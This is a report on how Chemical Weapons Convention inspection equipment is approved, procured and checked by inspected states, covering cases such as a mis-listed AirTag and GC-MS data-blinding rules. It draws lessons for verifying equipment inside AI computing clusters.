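# Approval and host checks of inspection equipment under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and their use for AI clusters

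## How chemical inspections work and why the equipment matters to both sides

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty, in force since 1997, that bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors check that states comply. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries it out. In Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have (OPCW, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). The treaty has 193 member states, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness*.

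Inspectors bring their own instruments and computers, and the treaty has rules about which items they may bring, who looks after them and how the inspected state may check them. The rules are meant to let inspectors take measuring devices into a site full of secrets when neither side trusts the other. Anyone inspecting a large AI computing centre would face the same problem.

Under the convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds it in amounts that fit that use. Many ordinary products are made from chemicals that could also go into a weapon, so finding a substance is rarely enough. Inspectors have to work out what a plant does with it, which means looking closely at the business of companies that have done nothing wrong.

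Three bodies make up the OPCW. All member states sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which takes the main decisions. An Executive Council of 41 members supervises the work between the Conference's sessions. The Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff under a Director-General, employs the inspectors and keeps their equipment. Each member state has a National Authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW. In Britain it is a team in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The treaty calls a state under inspection the "inspected State Party", which this report shortens to "host". The treaty uses "Host State" more narrowly, for a state on whose territory another state's facility stands.

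### From notice to report

Each member state declares its relevant plants every year, and inspectors visit them to check whether the declarations are true. How closely they look depends on what the plant makes. Schedule 1 of the treaty lists chemicals with a history as weapons and little or no other use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk but that armies have also used. Inspectors also visit plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because those plants could switch to making more dangerous ones.

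The last group makes up most of the work. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 states in 2025, or about four a week. Of these, 130 were at the unlisted plants, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 and 10 at Schedule 3. The Secretariat planned 210 for 2026, but in March the Director-General doubted that it could do them all, citing security, travel costs and restrictions in several states. Funding has since become the more pressing problem. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that a quarter of the €83 million annual budget was missing, largely because of unpaid American contributions, and that the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, had told staff that operational activities would pause in December.

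The British National Authority has written a handbook for companies, the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, which follows an inspection from the first telephone call. With the deadlines from the treaty added, it goes like this:

1. The Secretariat gives notice to the National Authority, which rings the company at once. A Schedule 2 site gets at least 48 hours before the team reaches it, and a Schedule 3 or unlisted site at least 120. For Schedule 1 the minimum is 24 hours before the team lands in the country.

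2. The team, usually two to four people, arrives at a point of entry, in Britain one of six airports. British officials check the inspectors' passports and their mandate, the signed instructions from the Director-General. They also check the equipment, which travels in sealed holdalls. The host then has to help the team reach the site within 12 hours of landing.

3. At the plant, company staff explain what the site does. The treaty allows three hours for this briefing; the British officials find that one is usually enough. The inspectors set up in a lockable room, which they lock and seal whenever they leave it.

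4. The inspection proper is part walk and part bookkeeping. Inspectors look at production plants, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and sometimes the first-aid room, then compare the company's records with its declaration. For listed chemicals they work out a mass balance: what came in and what the plant made, set against what it used, sold and threw away. Now and then they ask for samples. They have up to 24 hours at a Schedule 3 or unlisted site, up to 96 at a Schedule 2 site, and no fixed limit at a Schedule 1 facility.

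5. Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors present preliminary findings, and the host can point out errors or sensitive business information before both sides sign. British officials make sure that the team has erased its computers' hard drives and is carrying off no documents without the company's consent. The final report is due ten days after the inspection under the treaty, as the copy in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has it, though the British handbook gives two weeks as usual. The host may attach comments.

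Inspectors may not operate the plant. If they want a valve opened or a sample taken, they ask site staff, who normally do it while the inspectors watch.

Most inspections lead to at most a correction to a company's address or a production figure. A serious outcome is an "uncertainty", which inspectors note when missing records or refused access prevent them from confirming that nobody has diverted chemicals or secretly made a Schedule 1 chemical. The British officials say uncertainties are very rare, and warn that other members read one as a sign that the state is breaking the treaty. An honest host therefore has its own reason to want accurate instruments, since a false reading could do it real harm.

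Any member can also demand a challenge inspection, a harsher kind of visit, at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. It comes with 12 hours' notice and can last up to 84 hours. No state has ever requested one, so practical experience with the equipment rules comes from more cooperative visits, and there is less of it for cases where one government has openly accused another.

### What the host fears and what the inspectors fear

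The host worries that an instrument will gather more than the inspection needs. A chemical company's process may be worth more than its stock, and a military site has secrets unrelated to chemistry. An instrument that can identify any compound in a sample could reveal the ingredient in a company's unreleased pesticide as well as a banned precursor. To limit this risk, Article VIII requires the OPCW to work in the "least intrusive manner possible" that still meets its objectives, and Article VI requires the Secretariat to avoid undue intrusion into lawful chemical work.

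A company can limit what inspectors see by putting papers away, covering a machine with a sheet, logging off computers, or letting inspectors pick one filing cabinet at random instead of opening them all. British officials call this managed access and advise companies to use it sparingly, since a site full of covered equipment starts to look suspicious. These measures work less well against an instrument, which may record things its operator never notices and keep them after the inspection. The inspectors' laptops are the clearest example, which is why British officials care about the hard drives.

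Even a company that trusts the inspectors completely has reason to prefer that its secrets never reach the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, because hackers could steal them. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW detected and blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails, as well as an advanced malware campaign of a kind that could have given attackers access to its confidential files.

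The inspectors, for their part, worry that someone has altered the instrument to mislead them. A cheating host has a motive to do this and, without precautions, plenty of opportunity. The equipment passes through the host's airport, travels in a vehicle that the host may have arranged, and is stored overnight in a room on the host's premises. A small shift in calibration, enough to push traces of a forbidden chemical below the level that the instrument reports, would help a cheating host more than a broken machine, which would raise suspicion. The sealed bags and sealed room are meant to prevent such tampering. If there is a fire or a security scare in that room while the inspectors are away, the company has to tell the British escorts so that the team can come back if necessary.

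This is hard because each side's obvious way to be sure of an instrument feeds the other's fear. The host would want to take it away for a week and open it up, but the inspectors could never trust it again after that. Inspectors would prefer to bring a sealed instrument that nobody else may touch, which would worry the host because a spy would do the same.

### The bargain in the Verification Annex

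The negotiators dealt with this in four paragraphs of the treaty's Verification Annex, the long attachment on how inspections run. "Approved equipment", as the definition in the US government's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has it, means devices and instruments that the inspectors need for their duties and that the Secretariat has certified; the term can stretch to office supplies and recording materials. Paragraphs 27 to 30 of Part II, in the OPCW text, come down to this:

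- Paragraph 27: the host may not stop inspectors from bringing onto the site any approved equipment that the Secretariat considers necessary, provided that the type is on a list approved by the Conference and the item passes the check in paragraph 29.
- Paragraph 28: the Secretariat keeps the equipment in its own custody, calibrates and approves it, and must protect it specifically against unauthorised alteration.
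- Paragraph 29: the host may inspect the equipment at the point of entry, with inspectors present, and may exclude any item that does not fit the approved description or lacks the documents and devices that authenticate it.
- Paragraph 30: when inspectors need equipment that is already on the site and does not belong to the Secretariat, they may ask for it, and the host must comply "to the extent it can".

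The host cannot refuse an instrument on arrival because it dislikes what the instrument can do. If the instrument is of an approved type and has the right papers and seals, the host must let it in. Approved equipment in the inspectors' hands is also "inviolable", subject to the treaty's other provisions, so the host cannot use the check in paragraph 29 to conduct a general search. In return, the host can argue about a type of instrument before inspectors bring it, in the Conference, where every member has one vote. A single state can be outvoted, since the Conference may decide by a two-thirds majority when it fails to reach consensus.

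So most of the trust in the equipment has to be established before the inspectors arrive. The approved list specifies which types of equipment they may bring, and the check on arrival determines whether each item is of an approved type. A host official can do this check with the list and a few hours, but is not expected to discover everything an unfamiliar electronic device can do while inspecting it at an airport.

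The rules are somewhat different for equipment that stays on site. At weapons stores, destruction plants and certain other sites, the Secretariat can install monitoring equipment that runs between visits. Under Part III of the Verification Annex (Federation of American Scientists copy), the host may inspect any instrument that the team uses or installs at these sites, and have it tested with the host's representatives present. Inspectors have the same right over the host's own instruments at a destruction plant if they intend to rely on those instruments. A device left inside an AI computing centre for months would be more like these installed monitors than like equipment that inspectors carry in and out.

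### The same problem in an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a group of thousands, or even hundreds of thousands, of specialised computer chips joined by fast cables so that they can work on one task. The chips, called accelerators, are processors that do a great many simple multiplications and additions at once. Companies use clusters to train AI models, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and then to run the models for users.

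Those internal numbers are the model weights, and whoever copies them has the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. A hidden transmitter sending 32 kilobytes a second, far slower than a home internet connection, could send out the whole terabyte in about a year. An instrument that records too much in a chemical plant may reveal one step of a process, whereas a competitor who steals a set of weights has the finished product and needs only the computers to run it.

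For this reason, an operator with valuable weights may put the cluster behind an air gap, with no connection to outside networks except perhaps a few declared and controlled links. The gap keeps thieves out, but it also prevents inspectors from taking readings remotely. Any device that someone carries across the gap could breach it.

No treaty like the CWC exists for AI. If states agreed to limit how large a model anyone may train, or what a given cluster may be used for, inspectors could not check compliance by looking at the racks, because, as in chemistry, the same equipment serves permitted and forbidden work. They would have to take measurements, but the data they would want to measure, moving through chips and cables, may be exactly what the host is guarding. The measuring device would very likely be a computer as well, and its behaviour can change with its software while the case,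 label and seal stay the same.

Both sides would need to trust a measuring device brought into such a place. The host would need confidence that the device collects and sends out only what the two sides agreed (the host's assurance). The inspectors would need confidence that it measures accurately and that the host has not altered it (the inspectors' assurance).

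## How an item gets onto the approved list and into an inspector's luggage

Inspection equipment needs two approvals before inspectors can take it with them. First, member states vote in the Conference to adopt generic types, such as "binoculars" or "computer (notebook/printer)", with specifications. The Secretariat then chooses and buys particular models and decides that they meet the specifications. Member states don't vote on the models, but the Secretariat gives them a month's notice of each one and invites them to examine it.

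Some split of this kind is hard to avoid, since the members can't vote every time a camera goes out of production. But it means the host's protection depends heavily on the wording of the specifications and on the Secretariat's judgement of what fits them, and a few recent purchases fit them rather badly.

### What is on the list

The list in force is the OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010), which officials cite by its document number, C-I/DEC.71*. The asterisk marks it as a reissue of the original list of 1997, which had the same number. It has 93 lines in six groups:

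| Group | Lines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General inspection | 16 | tape measures, seals, cameras, GPS receivers, night-vision scopes |
| Administrative | 16 | notebook computers, satellite telephones, generators, shoulder bags |
| Analytical | 8 | mass spectrometers, infrared spectrometers, sample-collection kits |
| Non-destructive evaluation | 5 | X-ray, ultrasonic and neutron instruments |
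| Health and safety | 41 | protective suits, chemical-agent detectors, water bottles, sun hats |
| Medical | 7 | first-aid kits, patient monitors |

More than half of the lines (48) are for inspectors' health and safety. Of the few serious instruments, the most important for the host is the gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, which separates a sample into its compounds and identifies each one from the masses of its fragments. The non-destructive instruments help inspectors work out what is in a closed shell or container without opening it.

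Governments had to vote on duct tape because the host's duty to let equipment in covers only approved items. Inspectors use the tape to close the gap between their gloves and their protective suits, and if it were not on the list, the host could refuse it.

The specifications vary widely in detail. The compass specification is a single sentence requiring "a standard hand-held lensatic compass". The calculator must handle most scientific functions but must not be programmable. The specification for GPS receivers runs to more than a page and includes two prohibitions that matter a good deal for one purchase made in 2026.

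### The sun hat's twelve years

The Conference adopted the first list on 23 May 1997, less than a month after the treaty came into force. Within about a year, inspectors had found gaps in it. A task force from across the Secretariat drew up a long set of proposals, the OPCW's *List of New Inspection Equipment and Revised Specifications for Approved Inspection Equipment* (1998), which the Director-General sent to the Conference in October 1998.

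Much of the requested equipment was simple. The task force pointed out that inspectors had no approved clothing for wet weather and nothing to keep the sun off their heads, and proposed a wide-brimmed, mildew-resistant sun hat in canvas or poly-cotton. It also asked for duct tape about five centimetres wide, a miner's lamp to keep inspectors' hands free, and a compressor for refilling air cylinders on site, because full cylinders had to travel as dangerous goods and were expensive to ship.

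The Secretariat submitted these four items for approval again in April 1999, but they were not added to the list until November 2010. The OPCW noted beside each one that it had been submitted in 1999 and "never approved", without giving a reason. The delay may at first have been partly due to the members not having agreed on a procedure for changing the list. An OPCW committee recommended one in October 2002, and the Conference adopted it the same day. But the items were not added for another eight years, so the missing procedure can't explain the whole delay.

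The 2010 list omits other proposals from 1998, including closed-circuit television, a monitor that would clamp to the outside of a pipe and show whether anything was flowing, software for comparing three-dimensional models of a plant between visits, and a system for tracking sensitive items by satellite. The Secretariat wanted all four because on-site monitoring would cost less than keeping inspectors at a plant. Such equipment would also keep collecting information after the inspectors had left, which may be why it was omitted, though the list gives no reason.

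### Changing one line at a time

Between the two lists, members did make single changes, and they used different routes for new types and for revised specifications.

A new type of equipment has to go to the Conference for approval. The best-documented case is a small battery-powered temperature logger, described in the OPCW's *Item Recommended for Inclusion on the List of Approved Equipment* (2004). The Secretariat wanted it to track the temperature of medicines in the inspectors' kits and of chemical samples on their way to a laboratory. Heat could spoil the medicines, and without a temperature record, staff were throwing away drugs that might have been fine. Extreme heat or cold could also invalidate the analysis of the samples.

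The Director-General proposed the logger in October 2003. The proposal included a specification (−30°C to +50°C, accurate to half a degree, with room for 30 days of readings), a cost estimate, and the alternatives the Secretariat had rejected. The Secretariat then invited comments from member states and received no negative ones. The Executive Council recommended approval in March 2004, and the Conference approved the logger at its annual session that November. The Secretariat expected to buy ten loggers at €200 each.

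That settled only the generic type. According to the OPCW's *Information for Familiarisation Purposes for National Authorities of States Parties* (2016), which lists everything bought up to then, the Secretariat notified members on 2 February 2005 that it had chosen the Tinytag Plus, which became "legally deployable" on 2 March. This was almost 17 months after the proposal, even though nobody had objected. When the Secretariat switched to a different maker's logger in 2011, it only had to notify members and wait a month.

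Revisions to an approved item's specifications follow a shorter path. In 2002 the Conference sent the Council a draft procedure for approval and provisional use, and a year later it adopted its own decision, the OPCW's *Procedures for Revising the Technical Specifications for Approved Equipment* (2003). In practice the Council has approved such revisions itself. For the sample-collection kit alone, the OPCW's 2010 list cites four Council decisions, dated between March 2004 and June 2008. The OPCW's *Summary of the Fifty-Third Session of the Executive Council* (2008) shows that revisions for three items were on the agenda at the session that produced the last of these decisions. Most OPCW members are not on the Council at any given time, so they have no vote when it changes a specification.

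The digital camera came in by this route. Until then, the specification for "instant camera" had meant a Polaroid. In its 1998 proposals, the Secretariat explained that an instant camera is hard to enclose in a protective bag, so in a contaminated area both the camera and its photographs become contaminated. Film from an ordinary camera needs developing, which costs money and lets more people see the pictures. A digital camera works inside a bag, and inspectors can print its pictures on the spot. The Council approved the change in October 2008, ten years after the proposal. The first model, a Canon Ixus with a waterproof case and a small printer, became deployable in December 2009.

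By then a general overhaul of the list was under way. In April 2008 the treaty's Second Review Conference, which members hold roughly every five years to assess how the convention is working, asked the Secretariat to go over the whole list with help from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. It wanted a list that members could adjust "promptly as items become obsolete". The Secretariat circulated a new draft in March 2010 and corrected it in September after comments from several states. The Council recommended the draft on 6 October, and the Conference adopted it on 30 November, 31 months after the request.

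Some of the reasons given for the 2010 changes suggest that the equipment in use had changed before the list did. The Secretariat added ultraviolet-protective glasses to the line for safety glasses because inspectors were already using them, and it renamed the short-range radios "hand-held" to match the ones it had. The changes also added a hand-held satellite telephone for use on remote sites. The Secretariat was still certifying new purchases against this list in 2026.

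### Thirty days' notice

Once a type is on the list, the Secretariat can buy models of it without asking anyone, but it must tell the members. In a typical notice, the OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves* (2023), the Director-General announces that the Secretariat has bought additional items conforming to the 2010 specifications and intends to start using them 30 days after the date of the note. The OPCW's April 2024 invitation, under the same title, has the same wording. An annexed table lists each product's line on the list, its model and its supplier.

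The Secretariat sent out 47 of these notices between July 1998 and October 2019, according to the references in the OPCW's *Information for National Authorities of States Parties on Approved Inspection Equipment* (2020), the next consolidated list after the 2016 one. From 2017 to 2019 it sent three a year, in spring, August and October.

The latest notice discussed here dates from 16 April 2026, but there may be a newer one. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's archive catalogue, *OPCW institutional documents*, lists no equipment notice among its 25 newest entries, which run from 14 September to 2 November 2026. However, those entries don't cover the summer, and the archivists warn that the catalogue is incomplete and sometimes late.

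The Secretariat uses the 30-day period to meet a less specific requirement set by the Conference. The Conference adopted the list on the understanding that each National Authority "should have access to each item", and to information on how inspectors use it, a "sufficient amount of time" before its use on that state's territory. OPCW documents call this familiarisation. The Conference did not set a number of days, and the interval has not always been a month. The 2016 consolidated list shows a Dell laptop as notified on 18 March 1999 and deployable four days later.

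A state that wants to examine an item contacts the head of the branch that looks after the equipment, whose name and telephone number are in the notice. If the Secretariat denies it access, the state may forbid the use of that item on its territory. This provision gives no veto to a state that examined the item and disliked what it found, or to one that never asked to examine it. The Conference also did not specify what "access" includes. An official who may only handle a laptop and watch a demonstration learns much less than one who may open the case or copy the disk.

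A National Authority that ignores the notices and waits for an inspection may have only two days before the team reaches a Schedule 2 plant. According to guidance from India's National Authority, the NACWC, the formal notification of an inspection lists the approved equipment the team is carrying, along with the inspectors' names and arrival time. Officials can compare that list with past notices before the team arrives, but they are unlikely to have time to take up the invitation to try out an unfamiliar instrument in The Hague.

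### A laptop and a transformer from Amazon

The table in the OPCW's August 2025 invitation is surprisingly detailed in places. It lists a bag for carrying sample-preparation supplies as "available in two colours: sand and black". The Secretariat also notified members again about a decontamination lotion because its supplier had changed. It had done the same for an X-ray system in April.

It also notified them again about a laptop, the Lenovo ThinkPad X1 Yoga series, which it had first announced in November 2022. The stated reason was a "slight change of appearance". The caution makes some sense, since a host official at an airport has to check the laptop against the papers and may dispute one that looks different.

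Appearance is a poor guide for computers, though. The notice has no column for the operating system, firmware or installed programs, and "series" covers several generations of machine with different processors. The specification separately requires that officials be able to compare hardware and software with verified originals, so the Secretariat hasn't overlooked this. But a state that relied on the notices wouldn't learn about a new operating system, even though it would learn about a new lid. This would be a serious gap if someone applied the same system to a measuring device for an AI cluster.

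The ThinkPad also doesn't exactly match the 2010 specification, whose minimum requirements include a 15 to 17-inch screen and a VGA port (the old blue socket for monitors and projectors). X1 Yogas have 14-inch screens and no VGA port. This probably doesn't disadvantage any host, and the Secretariat has interpreted an outdated requirement sensibly. However, the Director-General states in the covering text that all the items conform to the specifications, which isn't literally true of this laptop.

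The power transformer in the same notice, a Bronson TI 2000, came from Amazon's Dutch branch. Other items came from a camera shop. Buying off the shelf could help a suspicious host, because it can order the same model, take it apart and learn what a normal one looks like inside without touching the inspectors' copy. The host would still have to establish that the inspectors' copy is equally normal. The inspectors also have no control over who handled an item before they bought it.

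Some of the generic types now cover products that nobody had in mind when drafting the specification. In the 2016 consolidated list, an iPad Mini and a Samsung tablet appear as components under portable camcorders, a thermal camera under night-vision scopes, and a document scanner under computers. Reading the types this broadly has allowed a list of 93 lines to last so long. A scanner is similar enough to a printer to be listed beside one, but a tablet has a camera, a microphone, radios and a good deal of memory, which is more than a reader would expect from "portable camcorder".

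### The AirTag

The OPCW's invitation of April 2026 lists four products: a magnifying glass, a head torch, a 95-litre trolley bag and an Apple AirTag from the Dutch electronics shop Coolblue. The head torch is entered as a "miner's lamp", on the line that was not approved until 2010, and the trolley bag as a "shoulder bag". The Secretariat described the AirTag as "GPS tracking equipment" and entered it on the first line of the list, Global Positioning System.

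An AirTag is a small disc that broadcasts a Bluetooth signal and has no GPS receiver. Nearby Apple devices pick up the signal and send their own location to Apple's network, and the owner can then see on a phone where the tag is.

The specification for the GPS line describes a receiver that inspectors use to establish the location of the inspection site, which is almost the reverse of an AirTag. The receiver must be "incapable of emitting signals" and must "not be capable of interfacing with other equipment". An AirTag that could do neither would be useless. The Secretariat has probably departed from the ban on interfacing before, because the Garmin GPSMAP 60Cx, which it notified in 2008, has a USB port for connecting to a computer. But a USB port that inspectors can leave unused is a much smaller departure from the specification than a device that transmits by design.

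The table has a column for any document recording the members' approval of a change to the specification, and the Secretariat put "N/A" there for the AirTag. The covering text again describes everything as conforming to the 2010 specifications. So the Secretariat was not relying on an amendment, and going by the wording of the list, the AirTag does not belong on the line where the Secretariat put it.

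The entry for hand-held satellite telephones may have been a better place. A year earlier, in the OPCW's invitation of April 2025, the Secretariat had listed two satellite tracking devices there, an ACR Bivy and a Garmin inReach Mini 2. That is also a loose fit, but a host reading "satellite telephone" would at least expect a transmitter. The tracking system proposed in 1998 would have been a closer fit, but it is not on the 2010 list. It came with its own specification, including encrypted transmission and tamper detection, and members could have debated where such a device may go.

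The Secretariat didn't say what the AirTag was for, so a host can't tell from the notice where the tag would be during an inspection or whether it would transmit on the site.

This departure is more worrying than the laptop's missing port, because the ban on signals protects the host by keeping a location device from sending information out. The screen size and VGA socket are there to make the computer useful to inspectors. The operator of an air-gapped AI cluster would care most about requirements that protect the host, and would not want inspectors to bring in a transmitter under a heading written for receivers.

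Under the CWC, the Secretariat itself decides whether a purchase fits the specification, and the notice does not require anyone else to agree before the 30 days end. An error remains unless a National Authority notices it in the table and objects, or a host official notices the mismatch on arrival and excludes the item.

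## Technical specifications that stop an instrument from collecting too much

A host official can catch a purchase that doesn't match its specification only because member states can read the specifications. When the OPCW Conference decided in 2003 how to revise them, it supported publishing them partly because this gives members "an opportunity to understand the operational characteristics and capabilities" of the equipment. Much of the text covers weight, batteries and temperature, but some rules limit what an instrument may record, keep or transmit. Those rules come close to a design guide for a device that a suspicious host could accept.

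The general rule is in Annex 2 of the OPCW's 2010 list. An analytical instrument must be able to identify and record the chemicals relevant to the inspection, and to suppress "the indication and recording" of everything else. Inspectors must be able to limit its output to whether chemicals on the treaty's schedules are present, and to remove detachable parts that could retain the site's chemicals or information. The host must be able to verify the suppression at the point of entry, since it would otherwise have to rely on the Secretariat's assurance. These requirements also apply "where possible" to other equipment, such as cameras.

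The more detailed rules guard against different things, and a few of them protect the inspectors:

| What the rules guard against | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Host's fear: inspectors see too much | Limited library, present-or-absent output, adjustable sensitivity and mass range |
| Host's fear: inspectors take too much away | Memory that can stay on site, removable drives and camera cards, GPS memory that inspectors can clear, no programmable calculators |
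| Host's fear: a device sends data out | GPS receivers that cannot transmit, satellite telephones whose emissions the host can verify |
| Inspectors' fear: the host alters a device | Seals, locks, software that detects tampering |
| Both sides' fear: a device differs from the approved one | Hardware and software that officials can compare with a verified original |

The rule on suppression came before the software that satisfies it. McGuire and Martin (1996), in *A Data Analysis Routine to Protect Confidential Information During GC-MS Analysis*, traced the rule to an expert group that prepared for inspections before the treaty came into force, and quoted wording almost identical to that of 2010. They were at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, trying to write a program that met the rule, and described their work as unfinished. NIST, the US government's measurement laboratory,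 had begun a similar project in 1995 with Defense Department money. By NIST's account, people could then tell whether a sample contained a chemical weapon only by going through the instrument's data file in great detail, and anyone who did so could also discover the other chemicals in the sample. For the United States and many other countries, this possible loss of business secrets was a critical issue in accepting the treaty.

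### What the spectrometer may show

A gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer (GC-MS) vaporises a tiny amount of a sample and uses a stream of gas to carry it through a long, thin tube, from which different compounds emerge at different times. The instrument then breaks each compound into fragments and measures their masses, which form a pattern that software can compare with a library of known patterns.

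The comparison can be very fine. Forman and Gregg (2014), in *Chemical Analysis in Verification*, give an example with two nerve agents from the same family as VX, whose main fragments have identical masses. Small differences in the rest of the pattern distinguish them, and each matched its library entry with a score of 97 out of 100. (Forman was the OPCW's science policy adviser at the time, and Gregg ran its laboratory.)

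The same instrument could identify a company's secret ingredient if its library contained the right entry. The specification therefore restricts the library to chemicals relevant to the convention, and inspectors must be able to narrow it further to the compounds relevant to a particular inspection. Their library is the OPCW Central Analytical Database, which held data on about 5,000 compounds in 2014, according to an information sheet from the OPCW Laboratory. Outside experts validate new entries and the Executive Council approves them, so governments help decide what the instrument can recognise as well as which type of instrument is used. When no restriction applies, inspectors can also search commercial libraries, which cover hundreds of thousands of compounds.

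The software must also be able to limit the display to "present" or "absent", and to reduce the instrument's sensitivity and the range of masses it uses. The specification gives no reason for the last two limits. Presumably, lower sensitivity keeps traces of unrelated products out of the results, and a narrower mass range leaves out fragments that would help to identify other compounds.

The most private setting may be selected-ion monitoring, in which the instrument measures only a few chosen masses and never records the rest. The specification requires the instrument to detect 5 nanograms of malathion, a common insecticide, in this mode, compared with 50 nanograms when it scans the full range. So recording less can make an instrument more sensitive, and the interests of the two sides don't always conflict. But inspectors have to know in advance what they are looking for, and a few masses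 are weaker evidence than a whole pattern.

For a full scan, the filtering depends on AMDIS, which came out of NIST's project and is named in the specification. The program mainly separates compounds that leave the tube at almost the same moment, then looks each one up. Mallard, Stein and Toropov describe it as designed to work without input from an analyst. This suits a host with secrets in the sample, who would prefer that nobody examine the data by eye, although a check by an experienced chemist would be useful in most laboratories. Forman and Gregg explain that AMDIS searches only for compounds in the reference database and can restrict access to everything else. The specification also calls for "dual-mode software for blinding", the two modes presumably being open and restricted.

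Some companies insist on the restricted mode, but the OPCW Laboratory warns that it may prevent analysts from fully identifying what is in a sample. The Laboratory also warns that the database may lack the chemical that a plant is making, in which case the restricted display would show nothing wrong. The treaty lists some chemicals as whole families, with far more possible members than the database has entries. Because governments approve the entries, a government that meant to cheat could find out which chemicals were missing.

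False matches are another problem, which the Laboratory counts among its biggest challenges. Mallard studied the risk by comparison with NIST's own library in *Possible False Positive Identifications in Gas Chromatography/Mass Spectrometry (GC/MS) Analysis*. Restriction probably makes false matches harder to investigate, because the analyst can't search the rest of the data for an innocent explanation. The way inspectors divide a sample gives the host some protection. They split it into eight portions, use two on site, set five aside for outside laboratories, and give one to the host, which can have its own chemists check the result.

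Inspectors have a fair amount of experience with this, though less than the number of inspections might suggest. By July 2014 they had taken and analysed samples on 68 visits to Schedule 2 sites, and the Laboratory put the usual rate at eight to ten missions a year.

Of the five spectrometers that Forman and Gregg describe, only the large Agilent GC-MS could run in restricted mode. They list two infrared instruments, a hand-held Raman spectrometer (which uses a laser) and a smaller GC-MS called the Hapsite as "not set to work in restricted mode". The Raman instrument has no line of its own on the 2010 list.

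This may matter less than it seems for the infrared and Raman instruments, which are less sensitive and work best on pure chemicals. Inspectors used both techniques in Syria, and used Raman at a British military port to identify chemicals left over from destroying weapons at sea. Trade secrets were not the main concern in either place. The Hapsite is harder to excuse because it is a GC-MS, and the specification for GC-MS instruments makes no exception for small ones.

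### Where the readings end up

A short library protects the host only if inspectors cannot take the raw data home and search it against a longer one. The specification therefore requires the parts of a GC-MS that acquire, store and compare data to be independent of the parts that run the instrument, and separable from them. All data in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, must be able to stay at the site under the joint custody of the Secretariat and the host, so that inspectors can take the expensive instrument away without the stored data.

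The specification doesn't define joint custody, but it presumably means that neither side can access the data without the other. This would also help the inspectors, because if a dispute arose months later, the original readings would still exist and the host could not have altered them unnoticed.

One dedicated processor should control the instrument and another should acquire and transfer the data, while a portable computer with a detachable hard disk does the analysis. This separation works only if data cannot collect anywhere else, so the specification also forbids hidden data storage in hardware or software. The rule is sensible, but nobody can confirm compliance by looking at the instrument, because electronic instruments ordinarily contain memory chips, and a chip with room for extra files looks the same as one without.

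The same rule about leaving memory behind applies to the infrared (FTIR) spectrometer, which identifies a substance from the infrared light it absorbs. But the Conference adopted the rule with a footnote that reads, "It is impossible to do this with the current available FTIR unit." According to another footnote, part of the text needs rewriting to reflect newer portable models. In this case, what was on the market took precedence over the requirement, because the Secretariat buys commercial instruments and most of their buyers don't need to leave the memory behind.

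A stricter rule applies to a device that examines closed shells with neutrons. The neutrons make the contents give off gamma rays, whose energies reveal which elements are inside. Phosphorus may indicate a nerve agent, and sulphur with chlorine may indicate mustard gas. The software is allowed to process and store only the energies relevant to the inspection, so if it works properly, the memory contains no other data that would need to be locked up.

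The pipe monitor in the OPCW's 1998 proposals would have been simpler still. It could detect only whether anything was flowing, not how much, so it wouldn't have needed software to hide the flow rate. It would have stored when the flow started and stopped, and the state of its battery and power supply.

The difference between never recording data and filtering it out afterwards would matter even more in an AI cluster, because a device that read all the traffic and then discarded most of it could briefly hold part of the model weights.

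### Cameras, computers and telephones

Ordinary equipment has simpler rules. A digital camera must store its files on a removable card, and no images or other data may remain in the camera once the card is out. The host can then let the camera leave and deal only with the card. The listed name for the camcorder type includes "with removable recording media", but the specification doesn't ban leftover data in the same way. The Secretariat has listed the iPad Mini under camcorders, although the device has no removable storage.

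The laptop must have a removable drive that can hold at least 80 gigabytes of encrypted data, and it comes with an encrypted memory stick. Encryption protects a company's records if someone steals the laptop on the way to The Hague, but it also prevents host officials from reading the drive without the inspectors' help. Erasing the drive avoids this problem, and UK government officials check that it has been erased before a team leaves.

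The list says that a calculator must not be programmable, but it doesn't give a reason. A programmable calculator could store a company's figures, and inspectors could load unchecked programs onto it. Banning the feature is easier than examining it at every airport.

The GPS receiver must have a memory that both sides can check and clear when inspectors leave the site. It also must not transmit or connect to other equipment, and the AirTag could not meet either requirement.

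Satellite telephones have to transmit, and the treaty entitles inspectors to talk to their headquarters, so the OPCW's list restricts their transmissions instead of banning them. A telephone may not emit unauthorised signals without the host's consent, and the host must be able to verify that it doesn't. It may only use satellites that international organisations use. The larger terminals must also have a way to restrict which numbers inspectors can call, though the list doesn't require this for the hand-held model.

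These rules limit when inspectors transmit and to whom, but they don't let the host see what inspectors send, because the larger terminals have to work with encryption equipment. The specification lists a data rate of 2,400 bits a second but doesn't make clear whether this is a minimum or a maximum. At that speed, sending a terabyte would take more than a century, but newer terminals are much faster, so the listed rate is not a safeguard.

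### Seals and other protection against tampering

The rules for seals mainly protect the inspectors. A seal must be hard to counterfeit and must clearly show when it has been broken. It also needs a unique signature that inspectors can record, for example in a photograph, and compare with the seal later. Ideally, nobody could restore a broken seal. At minimum, restoring one undetectably must take more than 150 hours, and this figure must be independently verifiable.

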